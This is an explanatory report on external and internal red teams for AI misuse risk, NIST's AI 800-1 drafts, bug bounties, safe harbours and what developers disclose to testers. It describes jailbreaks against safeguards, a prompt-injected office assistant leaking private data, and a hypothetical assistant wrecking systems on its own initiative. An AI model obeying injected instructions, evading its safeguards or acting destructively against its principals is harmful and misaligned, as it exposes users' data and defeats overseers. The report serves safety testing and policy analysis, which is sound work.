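# External and internal red teams for AI misuse risk, and what developers must disclose to outside testers

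## Misuse risk, safeguards and who can staff a red team

In red teaming for AI misuse, a group of testers, called a red team, pose as hostile users. They try to get an AI model to help with something harmful, such as attacking a computer network or working towards a biological weapon, so that the developer learns of a weakness before a real attacker does. The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s was using a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour against a "blue team" that represented the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, followed by AI developers.

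A developer can staff a red team with its own employees (an in-house red team) or with non-employees, whoever pays them (an external red team). Many developers do both. Outsiders can bring expertise that the company lacks, and they may be more willing to report bad news. But they often can't test well unless the developer tells them how the model and its safeguards work, and developers keep those details from competitors and would-be attackers. Official guidance, including two drafts on misuse from NIST, the US standards agency, addresses this trade-off.

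### Misuse, accident and misalignment

The later of those drafts, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. This risk combines the probability of the harm with its size, so frequent fraud and an unlikely catastrophe can both count as high risks. The draft counts only marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. A model adds little if a library book would serve the attacker just as well. The draft also treats the model as one of several things an attacker needs, along with a motive, money and often the ability to do difficult physical work that a chatbot cannot do.

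Intent separates misuse from other AI risks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the sustainable-development institute IISD summarises it, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (such as disruption of the labour market). According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, malicious use means that someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm, while a malfunction means that the system fails or operates outside its intended parameters.

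Two examples from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, show the difference between misuse and an accident. In the first, an office assistant with access to company email reads a message containing an attacker's hidden instructions, obeys them and sends out private data. This is misuse because a person planned it. In the second, a chatbot gives a layman false legal advice, and a court fines him for relying on it. Nobody meant harm, so this is an accident. If the office assistant had wrecked the company's systems on its own initiative, against everyone's wishes, the problem would be a misaligned model.

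The distinction matters to testers because misuse involves a human adversary, so a misuse test has to imitate someone who has a budget and can change tactics when one fails. Some evidence is relevant to both categories, since a model's skill at breaking into computers is worrying whether a criminal directs the model or it acts alone.

### Two questions a test can ask

A misuse test can measure whether the model is able to do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards would stop a person from using it that way. A safeguard is anything meant to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts. Developers usually test capability first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, a model that crosses a capability threshold triggers a second stage, in which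 the developer applies safeguards and checks whether they work.

Testing what a model can do without separating it from what the model refuses to do produces wrong answers. A model that refuses every request about pathogens will score badly on a test of biological skill, and readers may conclude that it lacks the knowledge. Capability testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They also have to try hard to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which models attacked a simulated network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest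 budget. Such a score is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Effort matters as much when testing safeguards. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that reapplied the pattern at every turn of a long task. A tester who typed prompts by hand might have reported a much less serious problem.

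Misuse risk depends on both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A gap in the safeguards adds little risk if the model cannot do the harmful task, but when it can, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on them. UK AISI has published a worked example that feeds red-team results into an "uplift model", an estimate of how far the safeguards deter misuse, alongside capability tests and an analysis of likely attackers.

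OpenAI uses "red teaming" only for attacks on safeguards, and calls a specialist's trial of a model's abilities "subject-matter expert probing". Others, including the Frontier Model Forum, use "red teaming" for both. The wider sense is more useful here because the staffing and disclosure problems arise in both.

### One exercise from start to finish

A harmless example illustrates the order of steps that the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft recommends. Suppose a baking contest forbids entrants to copy last year's winning cake, whose recipe is secret, and a developer has promised that its model will not help anyone copy it.

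The developer begins, ideally before training, by writing a threat profile that describes who might misuse the model, for what task, in what way, and how harm would follow. Here the actor is a competent home baker with a laptop and a year to prepare. The task is to infer the ingredients from photographs and judges' notes, work out the proportions, and bake. The harm is a stolen prize. The model could help with the inference and the arithmetic but not with the baking. A pastry company that wanted to sell copies would need a separate profile because it has more money and a different aim. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, compared with what cookbooks already allow.

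The developer next tests the model's capability, starting with something easy to run, such as a written quiz on cake chemistry. If the model plainly fails, the developer stops there. If it does well, bakers follow the advice of a helpful-only version of the model in a real kitchen. If their cakes come out close to the original, the safeguards matter and the developer needs a red team.

The draft advises choosing red team members for their ability to succeed, including their domain expertise, independence from the developer, varied perspectives and lack of any incentive to fail. A domain expert can judge whether an answer is right, and someone practised in jailbreaks can get the model to give it, but few people can do both. Anthropic had the same difficulty in 2023 and taught its outside biosecurity experts to jailbreak, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*.

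The team then needs a definite goal, for example a recipe whose result most of a tasting panel cannot tell from the winner. A proxy task must be at least as easy as the real one, because failure at a harder task does not show that the real one is out of reach. Vague goals also cause problems. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers working under time pressure kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce and left the rest of the model unexplored. The measure of success should account for an attack's cost and payoff as well as how often it works. At two dollars a try, an attack that works once in fifty tries costs an average of a hundred dollars per success, which is cheap if the prize is five thousand.

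A red team's access and time should match the adversary's. Access can range from an ordinary chat window to the model's full internals, and the draft asks developers to give the team at least as much information as an attacker would have. An attacker might have a year, while the red team has perhaps two weeks. The developer can partly make up for the shorter time by splitting the task into parts or granting extra access.

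If the team finds a phrasing that works one time in fifty, it records the attack along with the team's composition, access, hours and success rate. The developer then adds a filter, and the team attacks again. Blocking a single phrasing is a poor fix. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a broader automated test, which uses a language model to turn experts' successful prompts into hundreds or thousands of variations.

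Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it to fewer people, or wait. It weighs the remaining risk and leaves a margin for tricks that attackers will learn later. The decision depends heavily on how the developer interprets failed attacks. A successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers, with these tools and this much time, did not find one. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks, it learns how well the vault resists burglars but very little about whether a con artist could get in.

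### The range of possible teams

Red teams range from the people who built the product to strangers whom the developer never invited. Microsoft used its own staff to test Bing Chat, its early chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 20 specialists from across the company, including lawyers and engineers, probed the raw model, and more than 50 later tested the product in weekly rounds. Some developers also keep a standing in-house team whose main job is to attack models. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals in fields from chemistry to education, and published a summary of their findings.

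Contractors work on more formal terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its third-party assessors payment, in cash or model credits, and that no payment depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). By default they get models and information intended for the public, and they get deeper access where a test needs it. Government institutes bring public money and, in some fields, secret knowledge. UK AISI describes itself as an independent technical partner to the laboratories and reports worrying capabilities and safeguard flaws to them.

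The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of team. Individual contracts differ.

| Team | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the developer tells the team | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product staff | Developer, as salary | Developer, around the product | Potentially anything colleagues know | Developer |
| Separate in-house team | Developer, as salary | Developer, often through the team's own managers | Potentially anything, including plans for unreleased models | Developer |
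| Paid contractors | Developer, in fees or credits | The contract; contractors often choose the methods | Public facts, plus non-public ones under an NDA | Contractor, usually after the developer's review |
| Recruited domain experts | Usually the developer | Developer picks the risk; experts may write the scenarios | Enough to use an early or less guarded model | Mostly the developer, in summary |
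| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Institute and developer, by agreement | What the developer agrees to share | Institute, within the agreement |
| Bounty hunters | Developer, for successes only | Developer | The rules of the challenge | Depends on the programme; private ones can impose an NDA |
| Unsolicited researchers | Themselves or their funders | Themselves | Nothing beyond public documents | Themselves, at some legal risk |

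### External and independent

Contractors and all the teams listed below them are external. Their independence depends on how much they rely on the developer for pay, and on how freely they can choose their tests and publish their results. A team can be independent in one of these ways but not in the others.

A contractor's fee does not depend on the result, but its next engagement may depend on the client's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that assessors who need access to future models face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them that access. The argument is based on incentives, without a documented case of a softened report. Such a case would be hard to document because the softening would happen in drafts that outsiders never see.

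Refusing developers' money removes only part of the pressure on an outside tester. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or employees of frontier developers. But it uses large quantities of free tokens from those companies, and OpenAI reviewed its report on GPT-5 for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. METR is mainly concerned with loss of control, but OpenAI describes the same review for third-party assessments generally, so a misuse tester could expect it too.

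Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue more broadly that the developer controls the terms whether it pays evaluators or only gives them access. They raise the same concern about embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

Government funding doesn't guarantee independence either, because an evaluator can depend on another tester as well as on a developer. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) require an independent evaluator to be able to judge and publish without undue influence, to run and repeat the tests, and to keep going over time. They examined joint exercises by national AI safety institutes, including one from 2025 in which Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation.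 Its staff are listed as co-authors of the report, but there is no sign in the published record that they ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. No developer employed the Kenyan researchers, but it is unknown whether they could have repeated the test by themselves.

### Bug bounties and safe harbours

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of flaws. Software companies have run them for years, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft recommends them for misuse. OpenAI's experience shows how much the terms matter. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems such as an attacker hijacking somebody else's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, which belong to private programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all five of its biological safety questions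 without triggering moderation. OpenAI vetted applicants, and a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

A bounty for breaking safeguards attracts people the developer would never have thought to hire, and it costs little if they fail. But it is weaker as evidence that the safeguards hold. Because it pays nothing for a careful search that finds no break, an outsider cannot tell whether a prize went unclaimed because the safeguards are strong or because too few skilled people tried to break them. An NDA with participants makes this even harder to judge.

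People who test without an invitation risk being sued by the company or losing the account they need for their work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that the implied threat of a ban discourages safety research. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. The draft recommends one for researchers who follow the company's published rules for reporting flaws. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, gives research done for extortion as an example of what does not count as good faith.

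The law only partly protects outside testers. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop bringing charges under the main federal hacking statute over good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says this does not necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne's remedy, described in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, is a standard promise that firms can voluntarily adopt. Firms that adopt it promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorised work. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside research more tightly. Under its own policy, Anthropic accepts that researchers may publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks them to coordinate the timing.

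A safe harbour gives researchers permission to test a model but no information about it. They see only what any customer sees and have to guess how the filters work. An employee can look up the filters but has the least freedom to tell anyone what is wrong with them. Each kind of team in between gives up some freedom in exchange for some knowledge, on terms that the developer mostly writes. The choice of who tests a model for misuse therefore has to be made together with the choice of what the developer must tell them.

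## NIST's two drafts and the dispute over external red teams

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is the US standards agency's advice on which red team to use and what to tell it. It exists only as two drafts. In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then NIST's centre for AI testing, told developers to rely on outside experts who are "meaningfully independent" of them. In January 2025 it instead told them to choose a red team for its ability to succeed, and listed independence as one of several things to consider. Its advice on what to tell the team barely changed.

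### Origin and contents

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to write guidelines to help developers red-team AI. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, published the first draft on 26 July 2024, the last day the order allowed (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The public could comment until 9 September, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

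The passage of the order that the institute quotes is about tests by developers and does not mention outside testers. The institute's definition of AI red teaming, which is the same in both drafts, also does not specify who employs the team. The July advice to use outsiders therefore went further than the institute's instructions required.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model must also be good, or easily modified to be good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety, such as helping non-experts make a biological weapon. The definition covers such models even if they have safeguards. The institute left accidents out of both drafts. It also left out many smaller, specialised models, though it acknowledged that people can misuse those too.

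Both drafts have seven objectives. A developer should identify how people might misuse a planned model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how it does all this. The institute reworded every objective in January but kept the order. Each objective has several practices, and each practice has numbered recommendations and a list of records a developer could keep or share as evidence.

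Practice 4.2 covers red teams that attack safeguards. The institute also suggests using red teams to check whether a thief could reach the model and whether a hostile user could evade monitoring. It suggests that developers consider repeating the red-team exercise if they add a safeguard late.

Neither draft is binding. The January draft uses the word "voluntary" in its first sentence. The July draft opens without it, though Miller described the whole July release as voluntary. Under both drafts, a developer may replace a recommended practice with its own if it documents the substitute and explains why it works at least as well, and no regulator checks the explanation.

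### Still a draft in late 2026

The institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. The draft had other legal bases, including the National AI Initiative Act and an October 2024 national security memorandum that told the institute to issue testing guidance. NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In early December 2026 CAISI's list of updates at NIST still included the second draft of AI 800-1 and showed no final version or withdrawal.

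The centre has changed its name again. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's page for CAISI is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the old abbreviation remains in many places. The centre's listed tasks include writing guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems, so it could still finish AI 800-1.

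NIST has worked on other documents instead. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it announced draft AI 800-2, which covers tests that a computer can run and score, and it took comments until 31 March 2026. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of evaluation results, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after release. The newest document is a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. NIST announced it on 24 November 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

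Of these documents, the uplift draft is the most closely related to misuse, because a model's marginal risk depends on its uplift. But judging by their subjects, none of the newer documents replaces AI 800-1 as guidance on who should attack a model's safeguards. The January 2025 text is still NIST's latest detailed advice on that question, almost two years after NIST asked for comments on it.

### What changed in Practice 4.2

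The table sets the recommendations side by side.

| Point | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Before calling misuse unlikely, verify that a well-resourced team fails | Evaluate whether a well-resourced team can succeed |
| Choice of team | Able to reach the goal; made up of independent outside experts; no conflicting incentives | Able to succeed, considering expertise, independence, diversity of perspectives and incentives |
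| Goal | Set in advance, with incentives and accountability | The same, plus a measure of success |
| Gaps between the team and real attackers | Consider extra resources or an easier task; allow for remaining gaps when reading the results | Consider extra resources or an easier task |
| Information | At least what an attacker would have; state what the team lacks about safeguards | The same |
| Legal protection | Consider waiving terms of service and indemnifying the team | Consider waiving terms of service and legal liability; reduce institutional obstacles too |
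| Access | Find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds | The same |
| Versions of the model | No separate recommendation | Consider testing without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product |
| How long results hold | State the period | Consider what may become public and how quickly the developer could fix a flaw |
| Records | Goal, team, results at different levels of access, strategies tried | Risks, goal, team, access, time, high-level results, the team's own feedback |

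The guidance on choosing a red team changed most between the drafts. In July, the institute recommended that developers select red teams for their ability to achieve the goal. A separate recommendation was to "Rely on red teams comprised of external experts that are meaningfully independent". In January, the institute merged the two and dropped the word "external". Independence is still a criterion, but a developer can now let other factors outweigh it.

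Suppose a developer's biosecurity red team consists of eight employees, two of them former government virologists. Under the July text, the developer has departed from the advice and should explain why this team does at least as well as an independent one. Under the January text, it can cite the virologists' expertise and say that it considered independence, without further explanation. It should still consider incentives, because under both drafts it counts against the team if its members hold shares that will rise when the model ships.

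The merger also changed the reason for wanting independence. The January draft lists independence among the things that make a team likely to succeed at its task. On that view, it matters because outsiders may try attacks that colleagues would overlook or avoid. But a customer or regulator might also want an independent team because its report is easier to believe, a reason the January recommendation leaves out. An in-house team could be just as good at breaking safeguards and still fail to persuade anyone outside the company that it had tried.

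The July wording also had a practical fault. On a literal reading, developers should rely on red teams made up of outsiders, and employees have no part, even in a first pass before the outsiders arrive. The institute could have fixed this more narrowly, for example by asking for some outside members, or for an independent team only where the possible harm is gravest. Instead, it chose a list of unweighted factors, which almost any competent team can satisfy.

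The stated purpose of the exercise also became weaker. Under the July draft, a developer that wanted to claim misuse was unlikely had to show that a capable team had failed, so an exercise in which the team succeeded twice in forty attempts could not support the claim. Under the January recommendation, the exercise tests only whether a team can succeed, and the developer decides what two successes in forty mean. But the institute made the exercise more precise by requesting a performance measure and specifying that a substitute task should be no harder than the real one, including any difficulty the safeguards add.

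The new advice on red teams looks like part of a general move towards developers' discretion, and it needs no separate explanation. In July the institute asked each developer to name a level of misuse risk that it would not accept. In the corresponding January practice, the institute asks developers to match expected capabilities with suitable protections. The July draft listed cancelling a release among the options when risk is too high, while the January draft mentions changing or delaying it. The January introduction to the objectives lets organisations meet them in a manner "they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risks.

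The institute loosened its advice without becoming more confident in safeguards. In July it wrote that methods for evaluating them were immature. In January it repeated that warning and added that safeguards are often brittle, since a model trained to refuse a request will often comply when someone rephrases it. It also repeated that developers may lack the specialist knowledge to assess some risks, particularly chemical and biological weapons. If you accept both warnings, there was more reason to want good outside testers in January than in July.

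### What stayed the same

The January draft keeps the July draft's recommendation on information almost word for word. Under it, a developer should give the red team at least what an attacker would have, and should make clear where the team lacks full information about how the safeguards work. The main change is from "the system" to "the model", or to the finished product if that is what the team is testing.

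The second part is the only place in Practice 4.2 where the institute directly addresses withheld design details. A team that doesn't know a filter exists may report that a model is hard to break when the team has only tested it with the filter at its easiest setting. Disclosing what was withheld lets readers discount the result. But neither list of records has an entry for withheld information, so a developer could tell its testers what they were missing, publish a summary that follows the list exactly, and still leave outside readers unaware that the testers lacked those details.

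Both drafts also tell developers to make up for the ways a red team falls short of a real attacker. The July draft adds that developers should allow for any remaining gap when they interpret the results. The January draft omits that sentence from Practice 4.2, which covers red teams, but the idea still appears in its advice on capability tests and in its definition of a margin of safety, which mentions the extra time and resources that real attackers may have.

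The January draft also kept legal protection for testers, in a slightly different form. The July draft suggested an indemnity, which normally means that the developer covers a tester's costs if somebody else sues. The January draft suggested a waiver of liability, which normally means only that the developer gives up its own claims. On that reading, the January wording offers outside testers a little less. It also adds a request to remove institutional obstacles as well as legal ones, which is useful because a contract that takes four months to sign can stop a test as effectively as a threat of litigation.

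The July list of records included the strategies that the team had tried, so a reader could notice if nobody had attempted, for example, to spread a harmful request over several accounts. The January list has a high-level summary instead, which might not reveal such an omission, but it adds the team's own interpretation of the outcome. If the testers think that another two weeks would have broken the safeguard, the developer should record that opinion beside the success rate. For an outside team, having its opinion recorded may be more valuable than a fuller list of its methods.

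The institute also stopped asking developers to state how long a red-team result is meant to stay valid. A result can become outdated quickly, because attackers can use any technique that becomes public after the test. In January the institute still told developers to consider this risk, and whether they would learn of a flaw before the public did and could fix it in time. But without a stated period, a reader of a six-month-old result has to guess whether the developer still considers it valid.

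### Experts at the planning stage

NIST also removed the word "external" from its advice on planning, which comes before any red-team exercise. Practice 1.1 in the July draft suggested that developers consult external experts to find gaps in their threat profiles, and perhaps give them access to the model for open-ended experiments. An expert on poisons might think of a route to harm that no one at the company had considered.

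In January the institute split this advice in two. Practice 1.1 covers forecasts of a model's future capabilities and suggests involving "experts" without saying where they should come from. Practice 1.2 covers the threat profiles and lists expert opinion as one possible source, alongside real data and case studies. The July list of records included a description of the internal and external experts who took part and their roles. The January lists have no such entry, so a developer that followed them would not have to disclose that it had consulted only its own staff.

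However, the January draft describes deeper access than the earlier draft did. It mentions intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. An expert who experiments with a checkpoint can warn the developer while there is still time to change the training data or prepare a safeguard. A developer would probably show an unfinished model to its own employees more readily than to outsiders, so outside experts may gain little from the change.

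Both drafts suggest that after a model's release, vetted outside researchers might get a version with fewer safeguards to red-team. The July draft named third-party evaluators and auditors only as important parties outside its focus, while the January draft includes a short entry on them. The institute writes there that a community of such evaluators "helps maintain accountability for model developers", and that they can help to set standards for audits. So in January the institute still saw value in independent testing, but it no longer told the developer to arrange it before release.

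### What commenters asked for

The institute drew on comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society for the second draft, according to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The announcement lists five main changes: an appendix on evaluation methods, two appendices on particular fields (cyber attacks, and chemical and biological weapons), more emphasis on marginal risk, better treatment of open models, and advice for companies other than the original developer. The change to the guidance on red-team staffing is not on the list, and the announcement does not explain it.

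Industry's objections went beyond red teams. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies, submitted its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) to the institute on the day comments closed. In its summary, SIIA urged the institute to admit how little anyone can yet measure misuse risk, to supply technical guidance where it exists, and to label practices that lack such guidance "aspirational".

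That argument applies well to Practice 4.2, because the institute had conceded that methods for judging safeguards were immature. With such a label, the advice to use independent outsiders could have stayed in the text as a goal for developers to work towards. In a footnote to the January draft, the institute similarly acknowledged that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science, and that in such cases the practices mainly help a developer make progress. It nevertheless removed the advice on outside teams.

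SIIA also complained that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. In January the institute wrote that a developer's size and resources may affect how it applies the practices. This matters for red teams because a company with thirty employees may have nobody who can competently attack its safeguards, and may not be able to afford a specialist firm.

BSA, another software trade association, argued for in-house teams. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024 and later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. This is a general statement about a long document, and it is not evidence that the Alliance brought about the change to Practice 4.2.

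The Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation in Oxford, also sent comments from five researchers. The think tank IAPS, in its response to the first draft, mainly asked the institute to arrange the objectives along a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The January draft keeps the seven objectives but adds a diagram that assigns them to stages of the life cycle.

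Several of the January edits therefore resemble requests from commenters. This is weak evidence that the comments influenced the edits, because more than 70 people commented, many of them may have asked for the same thing, and NIST's staff could have reached the same view on their own. NIST's announcement does not link the new wording on red teams to any particular comment.

### What developers should publish

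Objective 7 deals with disclosure to people outside the exercise. Practice 7.1 asks developers for regular public reports on misuse risks and how they manage them. Developers should describe their evaluations in as much detail as they can without endangering public safety, and their safeguards in as much detail as they can "without rendering the safeguards ineffective". Both limits were already in the July draft.

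A developer whose filter screens questions about pathogens can usually publish the fact that the filter exists, which products have it and how often testers got past it. An attacker who knew the exact score at which the filter blocks a question could adjust a request until it just passed, so Practice 7.1 lets the developer keep that score private. The practice does not name anyone to check this decision, which leaves the judgment to the developer. It also does not mention trade secrets, so a company that withheld a detail about its safeguards purely to keep it from competitors would need another justification.

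The January draft expands what reports should cover, adding evaluations after release and plans for improving safety and security. It also gives developers more room to withhold information. They should share details about training data "when possible", a qualification absent from the July draft. They may limit access to sensitive records, for instance by showing them only to national security authorities.

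Practice 7.2 changed far more. In July its purpose was accountability, and developers were to share details of their risk management regularly with recipients who were independent of the development process and had the power to act on what they learned, for example by making deficiencies public. By January its purpose was to advance AI safety science, and developers were to share the details with other developers, companies that build on the model and others in the supply chain, "as appropriate". In a footnote, NIST warns against spreading classified or highly sensitive threat profiles and asks developers to weigh the danger of exposure against the benefits of transparency when they decide what to share with whom.

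The January draft drops the requirement that recipients be independent. Under the practice on reporting misuse, it instead calls for a record "for internal use" of possible weaknesses in evaluations, safeguards and risk management. Such a record could be franker than anything a company would publish, which is an advantage, but its readers would all work for the company.

These limits apply to publication, so they give a developer no reason to withhold the same details from a red team under contract, which can use the filter's exact score without publishing it. But the minimum in Practice 4.2 depends on what an attacker would know, so a developer need not give the team a detail it has successfully kept secret, as long as it tells the team that something is missing. A developer could follow the January draft closely with a red team of its own employees, a high-level public summary and no independent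 reader of the rest. Under the July draft, it would have had to explain its use of an internal team and the lack of an independent reader.

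## The argument for external experts

The argument for using outsiders in misuse tests has four premises. Some of the expertise needed is scarce inside AI companies. Outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. Insiders have reasons not to look for flaws or not to report them. The public has more reason to believe an outsider's findings than a company's own. A developer could address the first two problems by hiring contractors. The other two also require the testers to be independent, so a hired team whose report the developer edits addresses them only partly.

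### Expertise that companies lack

A misuse test may need someone who has grown viruses or investigated fraud, and an AI company has little other reason to employ such people. OpenAI's account of its 2025 launch of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, says the company worked with specialists in biosecurity and virology on how somebody might misuse the product. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk concerned novices who get help with a known threat. Experts identified a second danger, that the model would directly help people who were already experts, and OpenAI prepared for that before launch too. Sixteen researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also attacked the product. Sixteen of their attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat.

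*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of how a developer runs such a programme. OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It starts with open questions about the new model and the kinds of attacker it expects. Employees set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities are likely to have grown. OpenAI then picks testers to suit those priorities. For GPT-4 it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, and for DALL-E 3 it prioritised misinformation and biased images. It may also choose testers who differ in profession, language, age and location. Testers can add other risks once they start work.

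A weakness of this order is that employees won't recruit an expert in a danger they have never thought of, and the experts they do recruit will mostly add risks close to their own fields.

OpenAI next decides which version of the model the testers get. Ahmad and colleagues compare four.

| Version | What it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, no safeguards | Early signs of the model's abilities | Hard to use, and unlike the model that will ship |
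| Unreleased, some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold | Still unlike the model that will ship |
| Unreleased, safeguards in and around the model | Whether some of the outer filters hold | May lack the live product's monitoring and account enforcement |
| Released product | How all the defences work together | Users already have it |

A developer that wants a warning before launch has to let people test a version slightly different from the one it will launch. Findings on an early version can also become obsolete before anyone acts on them.

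OpenAI gives testers written instructions, which may cover the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards and the risks to concentrate on. It describes the model only "to the extent appropriate". Testers looking for new risks can explore as they like, while those testing a familiar risk may get a threat profile and a fixed format for results. Testers record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why. OpenAI employees then decide whether the example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI also used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts from the testers' originals, creating an automated test that it could rerun cheaply.

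Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of external red teaming. Results go out of date as the developer updates the product. The method costs so much that smaller companies may be unable to use it at scale. Testers can suffer psychological harm from the material they have to produce and read. A newly discovered attack can help criminals if it leaks, and outsiders with early access gain an advantage over rivals in research or business. As models become more knowledgeable, fewer people can judge whether a dangerous answer is correct.

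The shortage of qualified judges has probably worsened since 2024. By late 2025, models were beating PhD-level experts by up to 60% on some of UK AISI's open-ended science questions, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A tester who would score below the model may not notice the one wrong step that makes a procedure fail. Few people would notice it, and any one developer is unlikely to employ them all.

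A rich developer could try to hire outside experts as employees. This works for skills it needs all year, such as jailbreaking and network security. It works less well for a specialist whom the company needs for two weeks before each release, and who may lose touch with laboratory practice after a few years in an office. A company also cannot employ experts on the politics of every region where people use its model. Some knowledge about weapons is secret, and only governments can supply it. Scarce expertise is therefore a good argument for using outsiders in biology, chemistry and local knowledge, but a poor one for ordinary attacks on software.

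### Flaws that insiders miss

The clearest example also concerns ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had already tested and released the product when a team from CAISI, the US testing centre, found two new security flaws that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that, under some circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but its team knew both conventional security and AI agents, and by combining the two kinds of attack it succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

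UK AISI's work with OpenAI in the same months is weaker evidence on this point. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on safeguards against biological misuse. It did much of the testing on prototypes that OpenAI was still changing, so OpenAI's employees might have caught some of the flaws later. UK AISI also had information and tools that no real attacker would have, and OpenAI attributes some of the discoveries partly to that access.

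UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so developers' own work has never been enough to stop its experts. The effort required has risen for the best-defended models. One leading model took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak using a publicly known weakness, while another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and a new attack. Protection also varies within a single model. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, says one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have invested most in preventing the harms that worry them most, so a tester who examines other harms may quickly find a weakness.

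Published figures exist for several much larger exercises. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty and a public challenge that tested classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on an open contest in which participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read. FAR.AI attacked four companies' models with a single automated toolkit for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The table also includes UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, as OpenAI reports it, and Anthropic's tests of a newer version of the classifiers. Anthropic does not say that those testers were outsiders.

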